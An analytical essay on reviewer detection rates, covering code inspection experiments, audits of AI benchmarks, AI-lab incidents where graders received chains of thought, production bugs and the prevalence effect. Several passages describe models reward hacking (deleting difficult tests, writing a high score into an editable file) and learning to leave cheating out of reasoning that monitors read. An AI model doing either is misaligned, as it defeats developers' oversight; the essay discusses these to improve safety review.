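Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, ran an experiment at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment company, during a commercial project to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form machines can run. The developers held 88 inspections over 18 months, each covering about 300 lines of code. The reviewers came mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They first read the code alone, by custom for no more than two hours, and then met to go through it and agree on the defects.

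The researchers randomly chose the reviewers, the number of reviewers on each team (one, two or four), and whether one team or two inspected the code. When there were two teams, the code's author sometimes had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began. The process took a median of 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines of code.

The median inspection found 12 defects per 1,000 lines, which would be three or four in a typical piece of code. Teams of two found more than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Using two teams of two found no more than using one team of four. Only 26 inspections used one team of two and only 13 used one team of four, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the extra reviewers.

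The results are counts of defects found, not detection rates, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Porter and colleagues considered estimating the total with capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between the defects that two reviewers find. They rejected it partly because reviewers often found completely different defects, and with no overlap the formula divides by zero.

The lack of overlap is still a clue to how much each reviewer missed. Suppose some code contains six defects and two reviewers each notice 60% of them, independently of each other. The chance that they notice no defect in common is only about 7%. If each notices 25%, the chance rises to 68%. At Lucent, the typical inspection had no overlap in what reviewers found while reading alone, which is more likely if each reviewer noticed a small share of the defects than a large one. But the reviewers could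 also have been good at finding different types of defect, or some of the code could have contained too few defects for overlap to be likely.

The inspection meetings provide firmer evidence, because about 30% of the defects found came up there for the first time, after every reviewer had missed them while reading alone. Reading alone therefore found at most about 70% of the defects present, and less if reviewers also missed some in the meeting. Earlier studies had put the share of defects first found in meetings anywhere from 5% to 25%, so this limit may not apply elsewhere. But someone who reviews a pull request on screen usually has no later meeting in which to catch what they missed.

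### The dispute over Microsoft's 15%

Of the issues recorded at the Lucent reviewers' meetings, 18% were true defects, 60% led to changes only in readability or coding style, and 22% led to no change. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, reported a similar share of defects at Microsoft, about 15%, while at least 50% of comments concerned how easy the code was to maintain. Their paper, a two-page summary of a talk, does not give the number of comments they examined or explain how they classified them.

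Even if the figure is right, it doesn't support the title, because it measures the share of comments that identify defects, not the share of defects that reviewers find. Two teams' reviewers could each write 100 comments, 15 of which correctly point to separate defects. If the first team's code contained 20 defects and the second team's contained 150, the first team's reviewers found 75% of them and the second team's found 10%, yet the figure would be 15% for both. The figure also depends on how many other comments reviewers write. If the first team's reviewers stopped commenting on variable names and wrote only 30 comments, it would rise to 50% without their finding any more defects, so a company that judged reviewers by it would reward them for not commenting on style.

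Entropic Thoughts, the blog that objected to Microsoft's figure, cites figures from two books. According to the first, review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time. That is closer to a detection rate, but the post doesn't explain how it was measured. According to the second, reviewers find roughly one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of the day, if they read fewer than about 50 lines in that time. Like Microsoft's figure, this one leaves out the defects that reviewers miss. It also looks optimistic next to the Lucent experiment, where dividing the median effort by the median number of defects gives nearly two person-hours per defect. The Lucent figure includes authors' and reviewers' time in meetings and counts only true defects.

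The two sides also disagree about whether review is worth the time it takes. According to Czerwonka and colleagues, developers spend an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and the median wait for approval is about 24 hours. A company could reasonably object to spending that much time even if its reviewers found most defects. It could also accept the time when reviewers found few, because review spreads knowledge of the code.

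### Approved changes that later needed a fix

Researchers can also study review by tracking which approved changes turn out to be faulty. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Code Review Quality* for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They examined 28,127 reviews of changes that entered Mozilla's main code during 2013. In 15,188 of them (54%), the reviewer had approved a change that the researchers later linked to a bug.

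A program made the link. For each later change that resolved a report in Mozilla's bug tracker, it listed the lines the change had removed or replaced. It then looked up which earlier change had last edited those lines and marked that earlier change as the source of the bug, unless it was made after the bug was reported.

This method can label sound changes as faulty. Mozilla's tracker also held requests for new features, and the researchers treated everything in it as a bug. If a programmer rewrote a correct line to add a feature, the change that introduced that line could count as faulty. In a manual check of 429 of the program's candidates, 9% involved only comments, blank lines or formatting. The method can also miss real defects. It ignores added lines, so it can't trace a fix that only adds lines to an earlier change. Fixing the holiday program by adding a check for negative numbers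 is an example. The method also misses defects that nobody fixed within six months of the end of 2013.

The study did not count the defects that reviewers caught, so even a perfect count of the ones they missed would not give a detection rate. Reviewers might have corrected an error in all of the 12,939 reviews without a later bug, or in none of them. They could therefore have corrected anywhere from 0% to 46% of the faulty changes that were eventually approved. This range excludes faulty changes that reviewers rejected outright.

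The study is more useful for comparing reviews. Reviewers with more pending requests were more likely to approve a change that later needed a fix, and reviewers who had completed more reviews were less likely to. Changes that more people had discussed were also less likely to need a fix. These are correlations, and the statistical models explained only 12% to 17% of the variation. Larger changes were more likely to need a fix, but this may be partly an artefact of the method, since a later fix is more likely to touch a change with more lines. Czerwonka and colleagues instead judged comments by whether the change's author found them useful, and found that the share of useful comments fell noticeably in reviews of 20 or more files.

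### AI benchmarks that people had already checked

The evidence closest to AI development comes from evaluation tasks that some people approved and others later re-examined. In 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that had passed the original screening in 2024. It found flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full set was flawed. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the full set because OpenAI had picked tasks that one of its models often failed. This selection could also have missed tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions. Those tasks are easier for a model to pass, so they would mostly be among the 362 that OpenAI did not select.

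The 82 known cases also limit how well the original screening could have worked. In that screening, developers excluded 1,199 of the 1,699 candidate tasks. If all of those were flawed, the screening caught at most 94% of the flawed tasks (1,199 of at least 1,281). If only 100 were flawed, it caught at most 55% (100 of at least 182). The audit therefore rules out near-perfect screening, but the screening could have been either good or poor. These figures assume that the developers and the auditors meant the same thing by a flawed task.

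For someone who uses the benchmark, the detection rate matters less than the share of approved tasks that are flawed. If most of the original candidates were flawed, a screening that stops 94% of the flawed tasks can still leave a set in which about one task in six is flawed.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, two careful reviews of the same 286 suspect tasks disagreed. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken and the agent-assisted review judged 200 broken, so both must have flagged at least 163 of the same tasks (249 + 200 − 286). The agent-assisted review therefore flagged between 65% and 80% of the tasks that the engineers considered broken. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as broken, and the engineers may have been wrong in some cases. Broken tasks make up at least 27% of the 731 public tasks if the agent-assisted review is right, and at least 34% if the engineers are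 right.

Reviewers of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath seem to have caught a much smaller share of errors. Second reviews found errors in about 5% of problems, while the 2026 revision affected 42%. If the same errors were already present in the same proportion during the second reviews, those reviewers noticed about one faulty problem in eight. This is only a rough estimate, because the set of problems, and perhaps the standard for an error, had changed in between. The second reviewers also had a harder job than the volunteers who looked for planted bugs, because experts had already checked the problems once and the remaining errors were ones that at least one expert had missed.

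### Applying these results to AI changes

In the code-review experiments, the Lucent developers inspected a compiler and the volunteers read short, self-contained Java programs. The experiments did not use reward code, training data or system prompts. Whether the detection rates apply to an AI company depends on how its reviewers and errors differ from those in the experiments.

Reviewers at an AI company probably know their code better than the volunteers did. At Microsoft, the code's authors considered only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. Not all useful comments are about defects, but someone who knows what the code should do is better placed to notice when it does something else. Braz and colleagues also expect people to pay more attention in their daily work, where more is at stake.

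Other differences make real reviews harder than the experiments. The researchers planted errors in every change they used, but most real changes contain none, and reviewers who rarely find anything may look less carefully. Real errors have also usually survived the author's own testing, while planted errors may include some that an author would have caught before asking for a review. At Lucent, for instance, code had to compile without warnings before anyone inspected it.

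The type of error probably matters most, given the gap in detection rates between the SQL injection and the negative number. For example, a grader might give a model one point for every test its program passes, but read the number of passed tests from a file the model can edit. The model could then get a high score by writing a large number into the file. A reviewer could see every relevant line but would have to think of a model doing something no honest programmer would do, much as the volunteers had to think of an employee buying a negative number of days. Reviewers who have seen models cheat this way may recognise the pattern at once. In the experiments, only 12% and 21% of reviewers noticed the two errors without a familiar pattern, so there is little reason to expect a single unprompted reviewer to find more than a small share of such errors.

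Reviewers also had these low rates under fairly favourable conditions. Braz and colleagues made sure that reviewers could find both flaws, and work out how someone could exploit them, from the code on the screen alone. By contrast, when Cloudflare's engineers changed their database permissions, the faulty query was in another program.

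## Errors that the reviewed material does not show

A reviewer can catch every error in the lines she is shown and still approve a change that causes a defect, because the defect can depend on how those lines interact with a file that the change doesn't touch. For example, a change to the function that saves a record of each training episode might add the model's chain of thought to the record so that researchers can read it. The reviewer checks every line, finds that the function matches its description, and approves the change. But a grader that another team wrote months earlier takes the whole record as its input. From the next training run on, it scores the model's reasoning along with its answer, which nobody wanted.

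This reviewer noticed everything visible in the change, so more time or care would not have helped. She needed to see the grader, or at least to know about it. Whether a reviewer can catch such an error therefore depends partly on what the reviewer already knows. The engineer who wrote the grader might have remembered what it takes as input and objected at once.

Defects like this one limit how many errors reviewers can find by reading a change. Suppose that 30 of 100 defects depend on something outside the changed lines and that reviewers notice 60% of the other 70. They find 42, and even with perfect attention they would find only 70. A company that tested its reviewers with planted defects could easily overlook this limit. If it planted only errors visible in the changed lines, it would measure a detection rate of 60% when the true rate was 42%.

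### Reasoning text that reached the graders

The invented case resembles an error that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026, which passed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the reward code in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the error occurred in three groups of tasks: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of tasks in science, engineering and mathematics. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't describe the faulty code, so outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer could have spotted the error in a single file. A training run with this error also looks normal, because the tasks run, the grader returns plausible scores and the model improves.

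Grading a model's written reasoning during training could spoil what Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls a boon for safety researchers. Suppose a model writes that it will pass the tests by deleting the difficult ones, and then does so. A grader that receives only the finished program may give it full marks, while a grader that also receives the reasoning may mark it down. The model can then raise its score by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. If it learns to leave the cheating out of its reasoning, the developers still have a model that cheats but have lost the text that would have warned them.

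Exposing the reasoning to the grader does no harm if the grader ignores it. Code that only checks whether the model moved a file to the right folder gives the same score with or without the reasoning. But Anthropic says that the reward code sometimes included preference models, which are trained to rate responses as people would and whose scores can depend on anything in their input. This error therefore let the reasoning affect the reward in at most 8% of episodes, and possibly far fewer.

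Anthropic had not meant to train on the chain of thought. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, the report it publishes with a model, to clarify that it had continued its practice of not doing so (Anthropic, 2025). That statement may well have been true, since the disclosed error doesn't involve Opus 4.5. The error did occur in the training of Opus 4.6, which came out two months after the clarification.

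Before Anthropic uses its training tasks, it checks them for ways to earn a reward without doing the task and for mismatches between what the prompt asks and what the reward code rewards. Anthropic reports that it found and fixed many problems this way, but that it has not quantified how effective the check is. It knows that the check missed some faulty tasks, because the model later behaved badly in them during training. A task can also have neither problem, and so pass the check, while its grader receives text that it shouldn't.

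Redwood Research calls Anthropic's process inadequate mainly because this had happened before. An earlier technical error exposed chains of thought during the training of Opus 4.6, in far fewer episodes but near the end of the run. Redwood thinks Anthropic should then have changed its process so that at least this mistake could not recur. Graders also received chains of thought during the training of Claude Opus 4, though apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid that. If so, the Opus 4 case may not have been a defect, since it is uncertain that anyone would have corrected it.

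Redwood speculates about the cause, and calls its speculation wild. It suggests that many groups at Anthropic probably build training tasks in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that perhaps nobody was responsible for preventing it. Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch such tasks fairly reliably would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These estimates may be too low, because Redwood made them after learning what the error was. Someone checking beforehand would have had many possible errors to look for, and might not have thought of this one.

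Anthropic also does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, though it considers some effect plausible. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. This suggests that its wording did not carry hidden information, at least in mathematics. But the test can't show whether the model has learned to leave something out of its reasoning, because the paraphrase would omit it too.

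Another objection is that Anthropic relied little on the model's written reasoning. In its risk report, Anthropic expresses little confidence that any leading model describes its reasoning completely and accurately, and calls reading that text a generally unreliable way to detect harmful intentions. It bases most of its case for the model's safety on other evidence. Redwood Research accepts this point and does not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. One of its researchers guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's mainly for reasons other than the incidents.

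The objection shows that the error was less harmful, but it gives little reason to trust the process. Anthropic unknowingly broke its own rule while training three models, and could just as easily have broken a more important one. Redwood gives the example of a company that accidentally trains a model on material similar to its safety tests. The model then does well on the tests, and the developers are falsely reassured.

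### The same error at OpenAI

Redwood's article praised OpenAI for seemingly having avoided giving graders access to chains of thought during training, and mentioned hearing that people there put a lot of effort into avoiding it. OpenAI later found that it had made this mistake too. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to detect the mistake automatically, ran it on past training runs, and found that graders had received chains of thought in part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the *trajectories*, the records of what the model did in each episode. Until OpenAI built the system, neither the people working on the problem inside the company nor a well-informed outside group had known about the mistake.

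OpenAI then investigated whether the error had done any harm. It compared graders' scores with and without the chain of thought and found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a score for how well someone can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, and the score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and again found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

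Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the effects were probably small. It judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the error would otherwise have caused. Its remaining concern was about rare effects that neither measurement would pick up. For example, in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model's reasoning might mention a goal its developers wouldn't want it to have, and the grader might lower the score only in those. Redwood thinks that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree in 3% of cases anyway, which would hide a difference of 0.1%. The model could still learn never to mention the goal, while the rest of its reasoning stayed as readable as before.

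In this scenario the decisive trajectories make up 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, which seems to be a mistake.) Redwood guesses that the training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Even that small a share would then be 150 million tokens.

OpenAI replied that it had run experiments in which it deliberately showed graders the reasoning, and that the properties it measured in the reasoning did not change. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the error had in any released model. Redwood found this compelling for those properties but suspected that rare admissions might respond differently. It estimated a chance of around 3% that the error had suppressed some of these admissions. It also acknowledged that OpenAI's staff might already have read enough trajectories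 to rule this out.

### A bug that appeared after an hour's pause

In March and April 2026 many users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse, and Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default for reasoning (in effect from 4 March to 7 April), a bug in clearing old reasoning (26 March to 10 April), and a system-prompt line on brevity (16 to 20 April). The reviewers of the lower default knew about its drawback, because they had measured a slight loss of intelligence, and Anthropic explained the new default to users in a message inside the program. But the lower default made the bug harder to find, because for almost two weeks both affected the same two models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a complaint that Claude seemed less capable could have been about either.

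The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that at each later turn the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. To avoid reprocessing the same history at every turn, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy in a temporary store called a *cache*. If the user is inactive for long enough, the servers delete the copy to make room for others. The next request then costs more, because the servers have to process the history from the beginning. To shorten the history for that request, Anthropic intended the program to remove the old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, and then go on as usual.

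In practice, a session that had passed the one-hour mark never went back to normal, because every further request included an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning and discard everything before it. Someone who came back from lunch would find that Claude kept losing track of why it had done things. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, this counted as a new turn, and Claude lost even its reasoning about the current task. Users noticed that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

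The bug also interfered with the cache. Because the program kept removing text from the history, requests no longer matched the stored copy, and the servers had to process them from scratch. Anthropic believes this caused a second, seemingly unrelated set of complaints, in which other users said they were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

The change had passed reviews by people and automated tools, tests of individual components, tests of the whole program, automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says the bug was at the intersection of Claude Code's conversation management, the interface through which it sends requests to the model, and the model's extended reasoning. A reviewer probably had to follow an instruction from one system into another, and across several requests, to see that it would never expire. A test that opens a session, gives the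 model a task and closes the session would also miss the bug, which appears only after a pause of more than an hour.

When complaints came in, two unrelated experiments kept the engineers from reproducing the problem at first. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, concerned how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers didn't see it even when they tested versions built for the public. They needed over a week to find and confirm the cause.

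Anthropic later had its AI models review the faulty pull requests. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the other code repositories needed for full context, while Opus 4.6 did not. A capable reviewer with enough material could therefore find the bug. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised, or whether it would have found the bug without the extra repositories, so it is unclear how much they helped. The company decided to let its review tool draw on additional repositories.

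### Why a 3% drop is hard to see

The problem with the line on brevity was even harder to catch by reading. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in most final answers. This was a reasonable request because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and the sentence contained no mistake. The harm came from how the models responded to it in combination with other changes to the prompt. Nobody could see that by reading the prompt, so Anthropic depended on measurement, and its first measurements did not detect the harm.

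A small drop is difficult to measure because chance affects every test score. Suppose that Claude solves 60% of programming tasks with the old prompt and 57% with the new one, and that a team tries each prompt on a separate random set of *n* tasks. Some sets happen to be easier than others, so the measured gap will vary around the true gap of 3 points. Its standard deviation, a measure of this variation, is

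√((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43) / n).

With 500 tasks for each prompt, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 3.1 points, slightly more than the true gap. The worse prompt would score higher about one time in six, and a conventional statistical test would detect the drop only about one time in six.

A more reliable test needs many more tasks. Statisticians often ask that a test raise a false alarm in only 5% of cases in which the two versions are equally good, and that it detect a real difference of the stated size in 80% of cases. The first requirement means that the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard deviations before the team believes it. To get past that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for *n* gives

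n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.2451) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

tasks for each version. The gap is squared in the denominator, so detecting a drop of 1.5 points would take about four times as many.

Anthropic does not name the evaluation that revealed the drop or say how many tasks it contained. It also does not say whether the score fell by 3 percentage points or by 3% of its earlier value. If it fell by 3% of its earlier value, a success rate of 60% would have dropped to 58.2%, and detecting that would take about 11,700 tasks for each version.

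A team needs fewer tasks if it tries both prompts on the same ones, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. If only the old prompt succeeds on 6.5% of tasks, only the new one succeeds on 3.5%, and both have the same result on the rest, the gap is again 3 points, but about 860 tasks are enough. That is still more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The reduction is also smaller if the model often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next with the same prompt.

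Running many evaluations creates the opposite problem. Anthropic found the drop in one evaluation from a broader set. If the set had 20 evaluations and the line had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would show a statistically significant drop. However, the same evaluation showed the drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which is much less likely to happen by chance. Anthropic was probably right about the line, and removing one sentence had little downside either way.

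A company might accept a 3% loss from one change, but developers make many such changes. If ten of them each reduce the model's success rate by 3% of its previous value, the rate falls to 74% of the original, even though each test may have shown no clear decline.

### Three faults in the serving software

Anthropic had a similar problem in August and September 2025, when three faults in its serving software overlapped. The earliest, a routing error, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the misrouting was concentrated in certain conversations. According to Anthropic, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

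The next fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software that runs the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The last of the three is the clearest example of a change that looks right when read. When Claude writes, the software calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks at random among the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that on TPUs the software sometimes dropped the most likely token when randomness was turned off, and they added a workaround. By August 2025 they had traced the problem to a mismatch in precision. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit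 numbers, so the most likely token could differ between steps. The engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and deleted the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, which occasionally returned completely wrong results for some models and batch sizes (the number of requests it handled together). A reviewer of the August change would have seen a sound fix and the removal of a workaround that no longer seemed necessary. The approximate method was still in use, but nobody had edited it. Even engineers who suspected a bug had trouble finding it, because whether it appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

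The table shows how long each fault lasted on Anthropic's own service.

| Fault | Model | Began (2025) | Ended (2025) | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| Nonsensical tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 August | 28 August | 3 |
| Nonsensical tokens | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Likely tokens dropped | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | 9–10 |
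| Likely tokens dropped | Opus 3 (probably) | 25 or 26 August | 12 September | 17–18 |

Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, about three weeks after the routing error began. Until then it had been unable to tell the complaints from normal feedback. Its uncertainty was not unreasonable. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, remarked that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. On 29 August a routine change in how traffic was distributed began to send many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply the same day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two.

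Before releasing a change to everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also make spot checks and release the change to a small group first. None of these checks revealed the faults. One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can complete a task despite producing a few bad tokens. The engineers also couldn't easily examine what had gone wrong for users, because Anthropic's privacy rules restrict access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback.

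Any benchmark would have had trouble detecting the fault because it affected so few requests. At first, 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server. If half of those failed when they would otherwise have succeeded, and each task took one request, a success rate of 60% would fall by 0.4 points. By the same formula as before, detecting that drop would take about 236,000 tasks for each version. A test that sent requests straight to a correctly configured server would miss the fault however many tasks it included, because the fault lay in how requests reached the servers.

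Anthropic also took several attempts to fix the nonsensical tokens and the dropped tokens, because each fault appeared in more than one model. It announced that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours, until it withdrew a software release for that model on 28 August. The dates match those of the nonsensical tokens, which continued in Sonnet 4 for another five days. For the dropped tokens, Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes a notice in which Anthropic described a bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as resolved. After withdrawing the change for Haiku 3.5, the engineers noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug and withdrew the change there too.

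Engineers notice a fault much sooner when it makes requests fail outright. In January 2026, another mismatch between the configurations of Anthropic's servers led the software that distributes traffic to overload some of them. According to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), the disruption lasted about two hours in total over two incidents. The routing error had a similar cause but lasted a month. Software can count failed requests, but someone has to judge the quality of answers to notice that they have got worse.

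A repair can also be incomplete without the changed lines showing it. OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning from API customers, and in August 2026 it closed a gap that let outsiders recover that reasoning. The security company Xint then found that the repair didn't cover a separate feature, which compresses long conversations. OpenAI fixed that on 23 October, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reported. A reviewer could have confirmed that the August repair closed the first gap and still not have known about the second. To judge whether the repair was complete, the reviewer would have needed a list of every feature that handles the reasoning, updated whenever engineers add another.

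## Rare errors and sustained attention

A reviewer can have all the relevant code in front of her, know enough to recognise the defect, and still miss it because defects are rare. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Most of the evidence comes from people searching images, such as luggage X-rays and mammograms, so it is uncertain how far the effect applies to people reading code.

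### The same targets at different frequencies

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that somewhat resembled airport X-ray images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did, although they could look at each picture for as long as they liked.

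In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists at work, because volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms under invented names to a hospital's routine breast screening, 50 with a confirmed cancer and 50 without. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, and none reported noticing that a case had been planted. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing that it was a test.

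The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% of the same cancers in the test. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were detectable. Each was found by at least one of the six readers in the test, and seven were found by all six. False alarms rose from 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic to 27% in the test, though that difference could be due to chance.

With only 50 cancers, chance could also have moved the clinic's miss rate by about 13 percentage points in either direction. More importantly, the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should be more motivated when they believe a patient is real, which would reduce misses in the clinic. But a false alarm in the clinic sends a healthy woman for further tests, while one in the laboratory has no consequences for a patient. That difference alone could make radiologists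 more reluctant to report a doubtful spot in the clinic. An experiment that varied only prevalence would be impractical, because radiologists would notice if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require thousands of healthy cases.

### Ability to discriminate and willingness to report

*Signal detection theory* separates two reasons why a reviewer might miss a defect. Suppose that each change she reads leaves her with some degree of suspicion. Her suspicion averages 0 for sound changes and is higher on average for defective ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The distance between the two averages is her *discriminability*, written *d′*, which measures how well she can tell defective changes from sound ones. She reports a change when her suspicion exceeds her *criterion*, a threshold that measures how much evidence she wants before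 reporting.

If *d′* is 2 and suspicion follows a normal distribution, a neutral criterion lies at 1, halfway between the averages for sound and defective changes. A reviewer who uses it reports 84% of defective changes and 16% of sound ones. If she raises the criterion to 1.8, she reports 58% of defective changes and about 4% of sound ones. Her miss rate rises from 16% to 42%, although she can still tell defective changes from sound ones equally well. With 20 defective changes among 1,000, the neutral criterion gives her about 17 correct reports and 155 false alarms, and the stricter one gives her about 12 and 35.

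The calculation also works backwards. If *H* is the share of defects a reviewer reports, *F* is the share of sound items she reports, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations of the normal distribution, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Both criteria in the example give 2, as they should. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, published the rates needed to calculate discriminability for a real search. Ten of their volunteers looked for a tool among 3 to 18 everyday objects at three levels of prevalence. The table also includes the discriminability calculated from the volunteers' average rates.

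| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Implied *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 |

The miss rate tripled while discriminability stayed the same. The discriminability estimates agree so closely partly by luck, since the last false-alarm rate is based on only about six false alarms. But the same pattern appears across the field. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Lower prevalence made people's criterion much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, and had no reliable effect on discriminability. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. More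 than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons were left out because they lacked the necessary data.

The mammogram study fits the theory less well. Its rates imply a *d′* of about 1.8 in the test and 1.4 in the clinic. If only the criterion had changed, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17% as false alarms fell from 27% to 20%, but they rose to 30%. The counts are small enough that chance could explain the gap, but the radiologists may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in routine work, for reasons unrelated to prevalence.

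Other experiments found no rise in misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that low prevalence did not raise the miss rate for lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. If errors are easy enough to distinguish (a high *d′*), a reviewer can require quite strong evidence before flagging one and still catch nearly all of them.

### Why a stricter criterion can be reasonable

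Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should become stricter when defects are rare. The best criterion depends on the prevalence *p* and on the costs of the two errors. Measured from the neutral point, it is

shift = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′.

With a prevalence of 2%, a *d′* of 2, and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the shift is ln(49)/2, or about 1.95. At that criterion, a reviewer of 1,000 changes with 20 defects finds 3 defects, misses 17 and raises about 2 false alarms. She makes 19 mistakes in total, compared with 20 if she approved everything without reading it. At the neutral criterion she would make almost 160 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms.

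A miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, so a company should not want its reviewers to minimise mistakes in this way. At a prevalence of 2%, the neutral criterion is best when a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes half an hour to clear up, a miss would have to take about 25 hours. The bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning took longer than that, since Anthropic's engineers needed over a week just to find and confirm the cause. But the reviewer sets the criterion, and the two errors affect her differently. If she objects to a sound change, she delays a colleague and looks foolish the same afternoon, whereas the harm from approving a faulty one comes weeks later and mostly to other people.

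### Searches that end too early

A strict criterion explains why a person sees something suspicious and does not report it, but rarity can also keep people from looking at the defect at all. *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) found that people decide faster that nothing is there when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers also look directly at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare. Encouraging a reviewer to report weaker suspicions will not help her catch a defect in the fifth file if she stops reading after the third.

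Fleck and Mitroff proposed a third explanation, that people see the target but answer too quickly. They gave another ten volunteers a key that reversed their previous answer. At 2% prevalence, these volunteers missed 27% of the tools at first but only 10% after corrections, the same as at 10% prevalence. They had evidently noticed many of the tools just as they pressed the wrong key. This explanation seems limited to fast, repetitive tasks. The volunteers took under three seconds per picture on average, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that it applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even when they could correct their answers.

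### What people believe about rarity

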